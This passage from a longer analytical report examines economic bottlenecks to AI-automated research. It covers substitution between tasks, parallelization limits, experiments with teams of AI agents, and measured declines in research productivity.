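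It is impressive that the result had the same sign in every field, but the study is only indirect evidence about AI. It compared teams with different members, not different machines, as Jones acknowledges, though he argues that the same principles apply. Combining people also differs from combining tasks, because a weak co-author may do a bit of everything badly, whereas AI may be excellent at calculation and useless at soldering. Finally, scientists don't form teams at random. When a famous scientist publishes with a beginner, the project may be a training exercise that neither expected to be important, and its low citation count would then be weak evidence of how their skills combine.

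The data also cover a limited range of ability. Scientists differ a great deal, but not by a factor of a million. The data can show how teams do when one member is several times better than another, but applying the formula to machines means extrapolating that pattern far beyond the range observed in human colleagues.

Jones proposes estimating σ more directly with PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The test divides the work into 8,316 tasks that examiners can grade one by one. Researchers could deliberately vary how well some of the tasks are done and measure the effect on the whole replication. This would give an estimate of σ for at least one kind of research that involves AI systems.

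### Evidence from computing

Computing, one of the inputs to research, has already improved enormously, while productivity has grown far less. Charles Jones points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Benjamin Jones gives a far larger figure, a 10¹⁷-fold rise in calculations per dollar over about five decades, while average productivity in the economy roughly tripled. His figure would require a doubling every ten or eleven months for fifty years, which looks too fast, but the gap is huge with either number.

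The history of computing in the whole economy rules out values of σ well above 1, but it cannot distinguish a value of 1 from a value of 0.5. Information technology has made up a few percent of value added since the mid-1980s, according to Charles Jones. If an input starts at 4% of spending and becomes 100 million times better, Benjamin Jones's formula gives about 4 million times as much output when σ is 2, which plainly didn't happen. Output rises by about 9% when σ is 0.5 and only about doubles when σ is 1. Since there is no ceiling on output when σ is 1, the input's small share of spending is enough to explain a small effect.

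The comparison is more informative in fields where calculation used to be a large part of the work. At σ = 1, an input with 20% of spending and the same 100-million-fold gain would make research about 40 times faster. Benjamin Jones gives an example from his own field, economics. A computer runs a regression with a million observations in a few seconds, while doing it by hand would take him his whole life, and he would make mistakes. Yet he sees no sign that economists now come to understand the economy ten times as fast as they did before statistical software, though he admits that this is hard to measure. Someone still has to find a convincing method and the right data. Charles Jones likewise observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people decide which matrix to invert.

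Telescopes and microscopes fit the same pattern. They improved on the human eye almost without limit, but astronomers still do not know what dark matter is. Benjamin Jones gives AlphaFold as another example. He thinks it helps drug designers but does not make them anywhere near ten times faster.

Nobody knows how fast the fields in these examples would have moved without the machines, which weakens the examples as evidence. If discoveries were getting harder all the time, computers could have made researchers several times more effective even though the pace of results looks ordinary. Charles Jones raises a similar possibility for the whole economy. Growth in the United States has stayed near 2% a year for about 150 years, through electricity, engines and computers, and he suggests that those inventions may be what kept it from slowing. The case for a σ below 1 in research is therefore reasonable,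 but 0.5 is closer to a good first guess than to a measurement.

### When the list of tasks changes

With σ = 0.5, a 100-million-fold fall in the price of computing should have cut spending on any fixed set of computing tasks about 10,000-fold relative to everything else. Spending on information technology did not fall like that, presumably because people kept finding new uses for computers and spent on them the money they saved on the old ones.

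The same can happen in a laboratory, and it makes σ larger in the long run than in the short run. A group that has organised its week around one slow instrument can do little with cheap analysis at first, because it has the wrong staff and its questions require the instrument. Over several years it can hire different people and choose questions that depend more on analysis. An estimate of σ from existing teams using the methods of their day would miss most of this. How far reorganisation can go depends on the field. Jones expects AI to have its largest effects where all the work already happens on a computer, as in designing algorithms, because that work needs no physical experiments.

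New tools can also create work for people, as Bronwyn Hall argues in a published comment on Jones's paper (Hall 2025). Jones reports that her example is particle physics, where computing radically improved some of the most important tasks but people still perform a large share of them, partly because new tools require new tasks from people. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* gives a similar example from genetics, where automated DNA sequencing created demand for skills that biologists did not have, and even led to a new discipline, bioinformatics.

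If AI takes over 90% of today's human tasks, and new tasks then appear that need as much human work as the remaining 10%, the effective q in Jones's formula rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the cap falls from 225 to 56. This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the new tasks purely as a burden. People usually accept such work because it makes the results better. Biologists, for example, took up bioinformatics because it let them learn from far more DNA than before. A speedup measured in the old kind of results would leave out that improvement.

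Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects to a weak-link model of the economy in which machines take over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, a rate based on a century of data. If research followed that rate, people would still have half of today's tasks after about 34 years. Bayesian Investor argues that AI will be far more general than earlier machines and will take over tasks much sooner. The model uses an elasticity of 0.2, which makes bottlenecks stronger than in Jones's examples, but the disagreement is mostly about how fast q, the share of tasks left to people, falls. The century of data covers machines that each did one thing, so it is weak evidence about a machine that can do many, though it is better evidence about how long organisations take to adopt one.

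### Slow fields and the wider economy

The second half of Benjamin Jones's double bottleneck is a similar average across all industries. Jones says that a combine harvester can bring in millions of pounds of corn in a day, while a restaurant meal takes about as much work to cook and serve as it did 50 years ago. As corn and computers became cheap, people spent a smaller share of their money on them and a larger share on restaurants, schools, construction and government services.

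Suppose half of all spending goes to industries in which AI raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 18% a year, the other half goes to industries that stay at 1.8%, and σ between the two groups is 0.5. The economy's productivity grows by about 10% a year at first. After 20 years, the fast industries' products have become so cheap that they take up only 19% of spending, and overall growth is below 5%. After 40 years, their share is 5% and overall growth is 2.6%, although productivity in the fast industries is still growing by 18% a year.

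Health has the same structure. A person needs a working heart, brain and lungs, so curing one disease adds only a few years to the average life if the other diseases remain. Charles Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the economy's weak links, so the large gains will come later.

But AI may help the slow industries more than earlier machines did. Benjamin Jones points out that much of the work in services is thinking, such as diagnosing patients, drafting contracts and deciding how to drive across a city, and that productivity there has been hard to raise because machines could not do that thinking. If AI can, it would speed up some of the industries that now hold the average down, though restaurants would still need people or robots to cook and serve the food.

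## More researchers at once: duplication, coordination and serial depth

Doubling all of a research field's inputs may not double its progress, because making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing. A bakery that doubles its staff, ovens and flour, by contrast, can bake twice as many loaves. Trammell (2026) starts from this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Extra researchers help only if they can find different useful work, do it at the same time and combine the results.

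Duplication grows quickly when people choose their own projects. Suppose a field has 100 promising directions and each researcher picks one at random, without knowing the others' choices. Ten researchers cover between nine and ten directions on average, with hardly any overlap. A hundred researchers cover 63, and 200 cover 87, so the second hundred add only about 23 directions.

Researchers can avoid most of this by telling each other what they are doing, but that takes time too. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people, and a team of 20 has 190. If keeping in touch with each colleague takes 2% of a person's time, members of a team of 10 spend 18% of their time keeping in touch with everyone else, and members of a team of 51 spend all of it. A hierarchy takes far less time because most people deal only with their manager, but information travels more slowly and managers can become overloaded.

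Even if researchers lost no time to duplication or coordination, some steps would have to wait for others to finish. A project's serial depth is the length of its longest chain of steps that must be done one after another.

### The parallelization exponent

The parallelization exponent λ in the growth equation covers all of these effects. Multiplying research effort by k immediately speeds up a whole field's progress by a factor of k^λ.

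| λ | Speedup from twice the researchers | From 100 times the researchers | Increase in researchers needed for a tenfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 32 | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 10 | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 4 | about 2,150 times |

Nobody has measured λ well. Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that 30 times as many parallel workers would triple progress implies a λ of about 0.32, with a range from 0.12 to 0.53. They also assume that compute for experiments is scarce, and λ should be higher without that constraint. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for the whole economy. With that value and a difficulty exponent β of 2.4, it finds that a rapidly growing population of AI researchers could produce more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress in a decade.

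Historical growth rates mainly show the ratio of λ to β, so they can't determine the two values separately. In the standard growth equation, when research effort grows at a constant rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that research effort grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, technology should then have improved by about 1.3% a year. Halving both values, to λ = 0.375 and β = 1.2, gives the same rate.

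If effort suddenly rises 100-fold, progress becomes 32 times faster with the first pair of values and 5.6 times faster with the second. In the long run, the technology ends up 4.2 times better than it would otherwise have been in both cases, but it gets there much sooner with the first pair. So a forecaster can fit a century of data perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of nearly six about progress in the first year of automated research.

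To estimate λ separately, economists would need cases in which effort jumped and nothing else changed. But governments usually raise research budgets in response to a crisis or a promising breakthrough that itself affects progress, and some of the money goes into higher salaries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says good estimates of the returns to research effort are particularly hard to get for frontier AI.

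Estimates of λ from human researchers may also be wrong for AI. When a field doubles in size, the newcomers may be less talented than the people already there, which lowers the measured λ. Copies of one AI system are all equally able, but they are more likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. λ may also not stay constant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a growing population of AI researchers could divide up the most divisible tasks first, leaving work that is harder to share.

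### More copies and faster copies

A project that needs 12 successive experiments of two weeks each takes at least 24 weeks, whether it has one researcher or a thousand. If a researcher also needs a week after each experiment to understand the result and plan the next one, the project takes 36 weeks. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast cuts the 12 weeks of thinking to 1.2 and finishes in about 25 weeks. Ten researchers who think at normal speed still take 36 weeks unless they can split each week of thinking between them, and the work of understanding one result is hard to split.

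Forecasts often multiply the number of AI researchers by their speed and treat the product as research effort. If research consists entirely of thinking and λ = 0.5, 900 copies at human speed make progress 30 times as fast as one copy, while 30 copies that each think 30 times as fast make progress about 164 times as fast. Both groups do 900 times as much thinking as one copy at human speed. The second group progresses faster because higher speed shortens every step, including the serial ones, and crowding reduces the gain from extra copies but not from extra speed. This advantage disappears in a project that spends most of its time waiting for experiments.

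Extra copies can speed up a chain of experiments by preparing for results that have not come in yet. Suppose each of the 12 experiments has two possible outcomes and the team knows in advance what it would do after either. It can run the first experiment and both possible second ones at the same time, then ignore the irrelevant one. Running three experiments at a time halves the project to 12 weeks. Finishing in eight weeks takes seven at a time, and finishing in two weeks takes 4,095. Each further saving requires far more experiments than the last, and in most research people can't list the possible outcomes in advance.

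Trammell considers the extreme version of this idea for AI research, testing every possible model at once and keeping the best. If a model had 10 trillion parameters and each could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Just storing them would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to learn from some experiments before they choose others.

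### What it costs to buy time

The best-known evidence on adding people comes from software. Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s and described the experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law, as it is now called, states that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project from colleagues who would otherwise be working on it, someone has to divide the work again, and more people have to talk to each other.

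Whether adding people speeds up a project depends on how much work is left. Suppose five programmers have two months of work left and their manager adds five more. In the first month, the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the old team's time. After that, all ten work at full speed. The project finishes in 1.75 months, about a week early. If there had been only one month of work left, it would have taken 1.25 months, about a week late. Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and he based it on his experience as a manager rather than a controlled study. AI copies that start with everything the others know should also need much less training than human newcomers.

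Economists have studied how much more a project costs when a company wants it sooner. F. M. Scherer analysed the problem mathematically in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966). A simple example shows why uncertainty makes speed expensive. A company knows ten possible approaches, exactly one of which will work. Each takes a year and costs 1 million dollars to try, and the company stops once it finds the one that works.

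| Approaches tried at a time | Average time (years) | Average cost (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

Trying two approaches at a time instead of one saves 2.5 years and costs an extra half a million dollars, or $0.2 million per year saved. The last step, from five to ten, saves half a year and costs an extra $2.5 million, or $5 million per year saved. That is 25 times as much per year saved, even though the researchers in this example don't interfere with each other. More money can't bring the average time below a year, because each attempt takes a year.

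Edwin Mansfield and colleagues (1971) looked for this pattern in industry in *Research and Innovation in the Modern Corporation*. They asked companies what particular innovations would have cost on faster or slower schedules. The estimated costs generally rose as the schedule got shorter. But these were managers' estimates for projects that never took place, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

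The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of running rival approaches side by side. In 1942 its leaders did not know which way of making bomb fuel would work, so they built separate plants to enrich uranium by magnetic separation and gaseous diffusion, reactors to make plutonium, and later a thermal diffusion plant. At Los Alamos, most of the early effort went into a gun-type bomb, but a small group worked on implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium. In 1944 physicists found that plutonium from the reactors would not work in a gun-type bomb. The laboratory could switch quickly to implosion because some of its staff had already spent a year on it.

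The project took about three years and cost about 2 billion dollars at the time. It shows that a rich sponsor can save a lot of time by funding several plausible approaches at once when it doesn't know which will succeed. It is weaker evidence of what happens when thousands more people join a single approach. The competing methods were also more useful together than their planners had expected. By 1945, the thermal and gaseous diffusion plants were partly enriching uranium for the magnetic plant to finish. No comparable project tried the approaches one at a time, so any estimate of the time saved is a guess.

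### Trammell's ceiling

If λ is above zero, research can reach any speed with enough researchers. At λ = 0.3, it would go 100 times as fast with about 4.6 million times as many researchers. Trammell thinks this is wrong, and that a field can absorb only a finite amount of research effort at any given moment. His example is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could do it in ten minutes, because someone has to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

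He therefore adds an input that he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that allow people or machines to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. A good simulator of the factory is one example, because engineers can test many changes in it at once. The effective research effort is then whichever is smaller:

$$\text{effective effort} = \min(\text{raw effort},\ \text{parallelization technology})$$

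If a laboratory's tools can coordinate at most 1,000 AI researchers, going from 100 to 1,000 helps, but going from 1,000 to a million does nothing until the tools improve. Trammell thinks this parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited research more than the technology did. If he is right, historical data contain little information about how many researchers can usefully work at once, because research rarely reached that limit.

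The ceiling matters most if AI systems improve the AI systems that do the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns and make progress accelerate. Trammell accepts that the past record of AI research is relevant, but says that the result also depends on how fast the ceiling rises, and he distinguishes three cases:

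- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research effort grows. The ceiling then makes no difference, and the standard forecast stands.
- It improves faster than the technology being researched but more slowly than research effort. Progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly.
- It improves only fast enough to keep up ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but the growth rate does not keep rising.

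AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with the same knowledge as existing ones, without years of education, and copies can share code, experiment logs and results directly. Trammell also expects that they will not leave to found competing companies. He therefore thinks that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large, one-time increase in how many can usefully work together.

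One current weakness of AI teams is that the copies are too similar. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are far easier to modify than brains.

The robot factory is a convincing argument for some ceiling, because nobody can do several rounds of testing in ten minutes. But it does not show how high the ceiling is, and a laboratory with ten times as many researchers as today might still be far below it. Trammell says the relevant number has barely been studied. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The fixed period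 helps separate the effect of crowding from that of rising difficulty. Researchers could see at what group size the agents start to duplicate each other's work, and how far that size rises with better coordination tools.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Several groups ran experiments of roughly this kind in 2026, and the results depended heavily on whether agents shared what they learned. In *AIRA_2* (2026), AI agents, each with its own graphics chip (GPU), entered 30 past machine-learning competitions. They stored their solutions in a common pool and built on each other's best ones. The table shows the average percentage of competitors they would have beaten.

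| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Four agents did as well in three hours as one agent did in 24, so four times as many agents were eight times as fast. The scores have standard errors of three to four points, so the true speedup could be quite different, but there is no sign of crowding up to four agents. Doubling the number of agents from four to eight made almost no difference after the first few hours. Adding agents also added chips, so a laboratory that adds agents without adding chips should expect a smaller speedup.

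When eight agents worked separately and only the best result counted, they improved quickly at first, then levelled off at about the score a single agent eventually reached. When the eight agents shared their work, they outscored a single agent given the same total chip time, by 3.1 points after 24 chip-hours and 7.5 points after 144. This is probably because the group explored more varied solutions, while a lone agent could get stuck improving a mediocre one.

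The researchers fitted a formula to these results. For N agents working for t hours, the score P is

$$P = 100 \times \frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = 0.973 \times \log_{10}(2.631\,t + 1) \times \log_{10}(4.854\,N + 1)$$

Agents and hours enter the formula in the same way, each with strongly diminishing returns, so it is best to increase both together. By this formula, the best use of 100 chip-hours is about 7 agents for 14 hours, and the best use of 400 is about 15 agents for 27 hours. The researchers tested no more than eight agents and chose a formula with diminishing returns before fitting it, so its predictions for hundreds of agents are weak evidence.

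Sharing can also do harm if everyone then follows the same lead. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) had AI agents write faster programs for graphics chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced programs that took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those of independent agents, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than those of agents that shared experience without roles. Because 33.9% is larger than 27.5%, agents that only shared must have done worse than independent agents in at least one comparison.

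In the largest controlled test, *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), up to 1,024 agents tried to rebuild existing programs from scratch within six hours, with no central manager. For the document converter pandoc, a single agent's program passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. These scores understate the benefit of adding agents if the last tests are the hardest, so the time to reach a given score is a better guide. The program first passed 30% of the tests at the 90-minute check with 8 agents, the 60-minute check with 32 and the 30-minute check with 128. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, so speed rose with the number of agents to the power of 0.4. This figure is rough because the checks were so far apart, and rebuilding a known program involves much less uncertainty than research.

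In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small company, with a chief executive that could hire up to eight specialists. These companies scored about the same as one agent that wrote the same amount of text, but took about a third of the calculated time. For a full company of nine, a threefold speedup means that speed grew with the square root of the number of agents (an exponent of 0.5). A single agent that thought for longer achieved about four fifths of the improvement in scores, so most of the benefit of the company was in speed rather than quality.

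The same study measured coordination directly and found that it took 12% of agents' working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. The increase fits a hierarchy and is much smaller than it would be if every agent talked to every other. Going from one specialist to eight raises the total from two agents to nine, so the time left for other work still rises about 3.6-fold. Yet the number of lines of code grew only as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, or about 2.3-fold from one specialist to eight. Coordination time therefore explains only part of the shortfall.

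The type of task seems to explain more of it. The exponent was 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification and 0.66 on open-ended tasks. This makes sense, because a program that has to do one particular thing needs only so much code. Zarov and colleagues warn that leaving the chief executive out of the count lowers the exponents, and that lines of code do not measure useful output. During training, their companies increasingly gave the main building work to one agent and had the others test and review it. Brooks recommended a similar arrangement, which he called a surgical team, for human programmers.

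Some research tasks stop benefiting from more agents after the first few. *AI-Supervisor* (2026) used between one and seven agents to look for gaps in existing research. The average score for the gaps they found was highest with three agents, although the best score hardly changed with the number of agents. *AutoScientists* (2026) found that nine agents were not the best number for every task, and recommends using no more agents than are needed to keep the computing power available for experiments in use.

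The closest result to Trammell's proposed experiment is discouraging. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared one agent with four working in parallel on four tasks. Using four agents raised the best score by 21% on one optimisation problem, but gave no gain in improving the training of nanochat, a small language model similar to NanoGPT. The nanochat result covers one task and only four agents, so it can't establish where adding agents stops helping, but it shows that extra agents can be useless even on a small, well-defined problem in AI research.

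Zarov and colleagues report that about 10,000 agents worked at the same time in the group that produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent, so nobody knows how much the additional agents helped. People also did some of the coordinating by choosing which version of the problem each group worked on, moving agents between problems and passing ideas between groups.

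## Research productivity: the measured decline

If each improvement makes the next one harder, a field can slow down over the decades even when it adds researchers without crowding. Economists have measured this many times, usually by comparing how fast a technology improved with how much research effort went into it.

In the growth equation, research effort L and the level of the technology A determine the amount of improvement in a year:

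$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} \times A^{1-\beta}$$

The growth rate, L^λ/A^β, stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which requires

$$\text{growth of effort} = \frac{\beta}{\lambda} \times \text{growth of the technology}$$

With λ = 1 and β = 2, research effort must grow by 4% a year, doubling about every 18 years, to keep a technology improving by 2% a year. If effort stays constant, the rate of improvement falls toward zero. If β were zero, constant effort would produce constant growth. If β were negative, each advance would make the next one easier, so growth would speed up even with constant effort. Cunningham and colleagues call this last case a self-sustaining acceleration and conclude that traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, are well short of it.

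When λ = 1, research productivity equals 1/A^β, so each 1% improvement in the technology lowers productivity by about β%. When λ is below 1, crowding also lowers productivity, so estimating β from a measured decline requires assuming a value for λ.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020). They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers. This measure therefore includes equipment, and counts a highly paid researcher as more than one ordinary researcher.

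"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares research effort across the whole United States economy with growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more workers and machines do not explain. Between the 1930s and the early 21st century, research effort rose 23-fold while this growth fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5.1% a year, halving every 13 or 14 years.

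That figure could be misleading. An economy might start with 10 products, each with 10 researchers and each improving by 2% a year. If it grows to 100 products, with the same number of researchers and the same rate of improvement for each, total research effort rises tenfold while average growth stays the same. Research productivity then seems to have fallen by 90%, although no product has become harder to improve. Several growth theories of the 1990s assumed that something like this was happening. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at single products and single firms, where those theories predicted no decline.

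Research productivity fell in almost every case examined. The clearest case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That pace hardly changed for four decades, but by 2014 maintaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The table gives this result and several others, with the β that each implies if λ = 1.

| What improved | Period | Research productivity, change per year | Implied β |
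|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (total factor productivity) | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 3.1 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection research | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Cotton yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 |
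| Cotton yields, with crop protection research | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| Sales of listed firms | about three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet chips have a far lower β because β measures the decline per unit of improvement, and chips improved about three million-fold. Each doubling of the number of transistors took about 15% more effort than the one before. At the economy's β of 3.1, each doubling of the level of technology would multiply the effort needed to maintain the same growth rate by nearly nine.

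The crop figures depend a lot on which research is included. Seed companies multiplied their spending on breeding and genetics, while research on pests and weeds grew more slowly. Including the pest and weed research makes the decline smaller, and for cotton turns it into a small rise. Yield is also only one of the things farmers want. An insect-resistant variety may give the same harvest with much less spraying, but a study of yields would show no gain from the research behind it.

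In medicine, Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates and divided this by the number of clinical trials. For all cancers together, the result fell from more than eight years per 100,000 people for each trial in the mid-1980s to just over one year in 2006. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 years to less than one. The number of trials is a crude measure of effort. Many trials aim to make treatment more bearable rather than to prolong life, and doctors may now publish small trials that they would not have published in 1985. When the researchers counted scientific publications instead of trials, the decline for all cancers was only about 0.6% a year. The number of new drugs per unit of research effort also fell.

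Research productivity at firms fell by about 11% a year, which is probably steeper than the decline in research in general. Companies tend to go public and expand their laboratories after a run of good years, so some of the later decline would happen even if discoveries were not getting harder to make.

Economists have found similar declines in other countries. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) applied the same method to firms in Germany and China. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year in Germany and much faster in China, where companies were rapidly increasing their research spending from a low level. *On the Decline of R&D Efficiency* (Miyagawa and Ishikawa, 2019) reported a decline among Japanese companies. These studies make it unlikely that the American result comes from a peculiarity in American data, but they use the same method, so they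 cannot rule out a flaw in it. The decline in China may also have a separate cause, since a country that is catching up can copy foreign technology at first but has to invent more of its own later.

### What a tenfold rise in effort buys

Suppose that automation permanently multiplies research effort by ten in a single step, and that λ = 1. Ten is 2 to the power 3.3, so the extra effort makes up for 3.3 halvings of research productivity. That is 43 years of decline at 13 years per halving, or 45 years with the more exact figure of 13.6.

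It would last that long only if someone introduced the extra effort gradually, just fast enough to keep growth steady. If all of it arrives at once, the economy uses it up much sooner, because research productivity falls with the level that technology has reached and not with the calendar. With constant effort, the growth equation implies that A^β rises by the same amount every year. If the level starts at 1 and g₀ is the growth rate just after the jump, then after t years

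$$A = (1 + \beta g_0 t)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \text{growth rate} = \frac{g_0}{1 + \beta g_0 t}$$

The figures for the US economy imply average growth of about 1.65% a year. A tenfold jump in effort raises this to 16.5%. With β = 3.1, the following years look like this:

| Years after the jump | Growth rate at that moment | Level of technology | Years of steady 1.65% growth needed to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
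| 0 | 16.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 10.9% | 1.14 | 8 |
| 5 | 4.6% | 1.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 1.8 | 35 |
| 18 | 1.6% | 2.1 | 45 |
| 30 | 1.0% | 2.5 | 55 |

Growth returns to its old rate after about 18 years. By then the economy has made 45 years' worth of progress at that rate, as much as it would have made with the gradual increase. The speedup averages 8 over the first year, 3.5 over the first ten years and 1.8 over the first thirty. The initial jump fades because fast growth uses up the easier improvements sooner, leaving harder ones for the same ten laboratories' worth of effort.

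Crowding shrinks the jump in growth but barely changes the final gain. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, growth jumps 5.6-fold instead of tenfold, and by the time it returns to its old rate, technology is 2.05 times as good as at the start instead of 2.1 times.

But automation may raise research effort repeatedly, not just once. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms) is growing about tenfold every year. This estimate is the product of a 1.5-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar, a 2.5-fold rise in spending and a threefold gain from better algorithms, which is 11.25, rounded down. If research effort in the whole economy grew tenfold every year, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, technology would eventually become about 2.1 times better each year.

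The calculation shows that if research effort kept growing tenfold every year, the historical decline in research productivity would not be enough to hold growth down. That decline, 5% a year, seems fast only because human effort grows by just 4%. The calculation is not a forecast, because most effective compute does not go into research for the wider economy, a field can't make good use of ten times as many researchers every year, and experiments would run short long before effort grew that much. Better algorithms also come from research, and may become harder to find.

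### A larger and less selective profession

Some of the measured decline may have come from a fall in researchers' average ability as their number grew. Suppose a country has ten workers with abilities from 10 down to 1, and its only laboratory hires the best two, whose average ability is 9.5. If the laboratory grows to six people, still hiring the ablest first, the average falls to 7.5. It then has three times as many researchers but only about 2.4 times as much total ability. Measuring research effort by the number of researchers would make research appear to have become harder, even if it had not.

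Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that a fall in researchers' average ability explains a substantial part of the measured decline in research productivity in the United States, where research has taken a growing share of the workforce. Nobody has ability scores for every worker, so they infer ability from earnings. Their model assumes that people choose between research and other work based on what they would earn in each, so the spread of earnings in both sectors indicates how talented the people in each are. They find that researchers' average ability has fallen substantially.

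Ekerdt and Wu describe the part of the decline caused by falling average researcher ability as temporary. Average ability falls as research takes a growing share of workers. That share cannot rise forever, and average ability should stop falling once it stops rising. If the rest of the decline comes from discoveries becoming harder, that part will continue.

If average researcher ability halved while measured effort rose 23-fold, and the measure of effort missed this completely, then effort really rose 11.5-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of about 20 rather than 41. The implied β falls from 3.1 to about 2.5. Selection would have to be far stronger than this to explain the whole decline in productivity.

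Bloom and colleagues' measure should already remove some of the effect of less able researchers, who earn less and so add less to total spending, but probably not all of it. The measure divides spending by the earnings of educated workers in general, and universities also expanded over these decades. If the average graduate became less able too, this wage is lower than it would be for a worker of constant ability, so the calculation overstates how much research effort has grown.

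Copies of an AI system are all equally able, so a forecast of automated research that takes β from human data without correcting for selection will be too pessimistic. With a β of 2.5, the one-off tenfold rise in effort would improve technology 2.5-fold, rather than 2.1-fold, before growth returned to its old rate. AI developers can also replace every copy with a better version at once, while a country has a limited number of exceptional scientists. These advantages don't help with improvements that are harder for everyone to find.

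### More patents, less growth

Research leads to growth in at least two steps. Researchers have ideas, and firms turn those ideas into better or cheaper products. Dividing growth by research effort combines the two steps. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separated them using 45 years of data on the patents of all US firms. They counted each patent as an idea and found that average patents per unit of research input had risen. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The decline was in the growth that patents did not account for.

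Total growth alone could be a misleading guide to research productivity. Suppose a firm's patents contribute one percentage point to its growth in both 1985 and 2015, while everything else contributes 1.5 points in 1985 and half a point in 2015. Growth falls from 2.5% to 1.5%. If the number of researchers has not changed, growth per researcher has dropped by 40%, even though research contributes as much as before.

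Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. The United States made them easier to defend in court in the 1980s, and many companies now collect them to use against rivals, so patents per researcher could rise without any increase in good ideas. Fort and colleagues partly answer this objection. If patents had become mostly worthless, their connection with growth should have weakened, and the study did not find that it had. The connection does not show that patents cause growth, however, because a firm that is growing for other reasons also has more money to spend on patent lawyers.

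The two sets of findings also conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Fort and colleagues relate growth in a firm's output per worker to growth in its patents. If that relationship is causal and steady, a firm that wants to keep growing at the same rate has to increase its patents by the same percentage every year. Unless patents per researcher rise just as fast, it needs more and more researchers. Bloom and colleagues would count this as falling research productivity, because they define an idea as a percentage improvement rather than a patent. Sustaining growth can therefore take more research even if each researcher produces at least as many patents as before.

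If the second step is the weak one, something other than a lack of ideas must be holding growth back. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas have become harder to sell. That could happen if, for example, innovative firms take customers from less innovative ones more slowly than they used to. Automated researchers would then easily produce inventions, but those inventions would improve living standards less than the number of patents suggested. AI companies might still speed up their own progress, because they can use a better algorithm without first winning customers.

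### Errors in the measures

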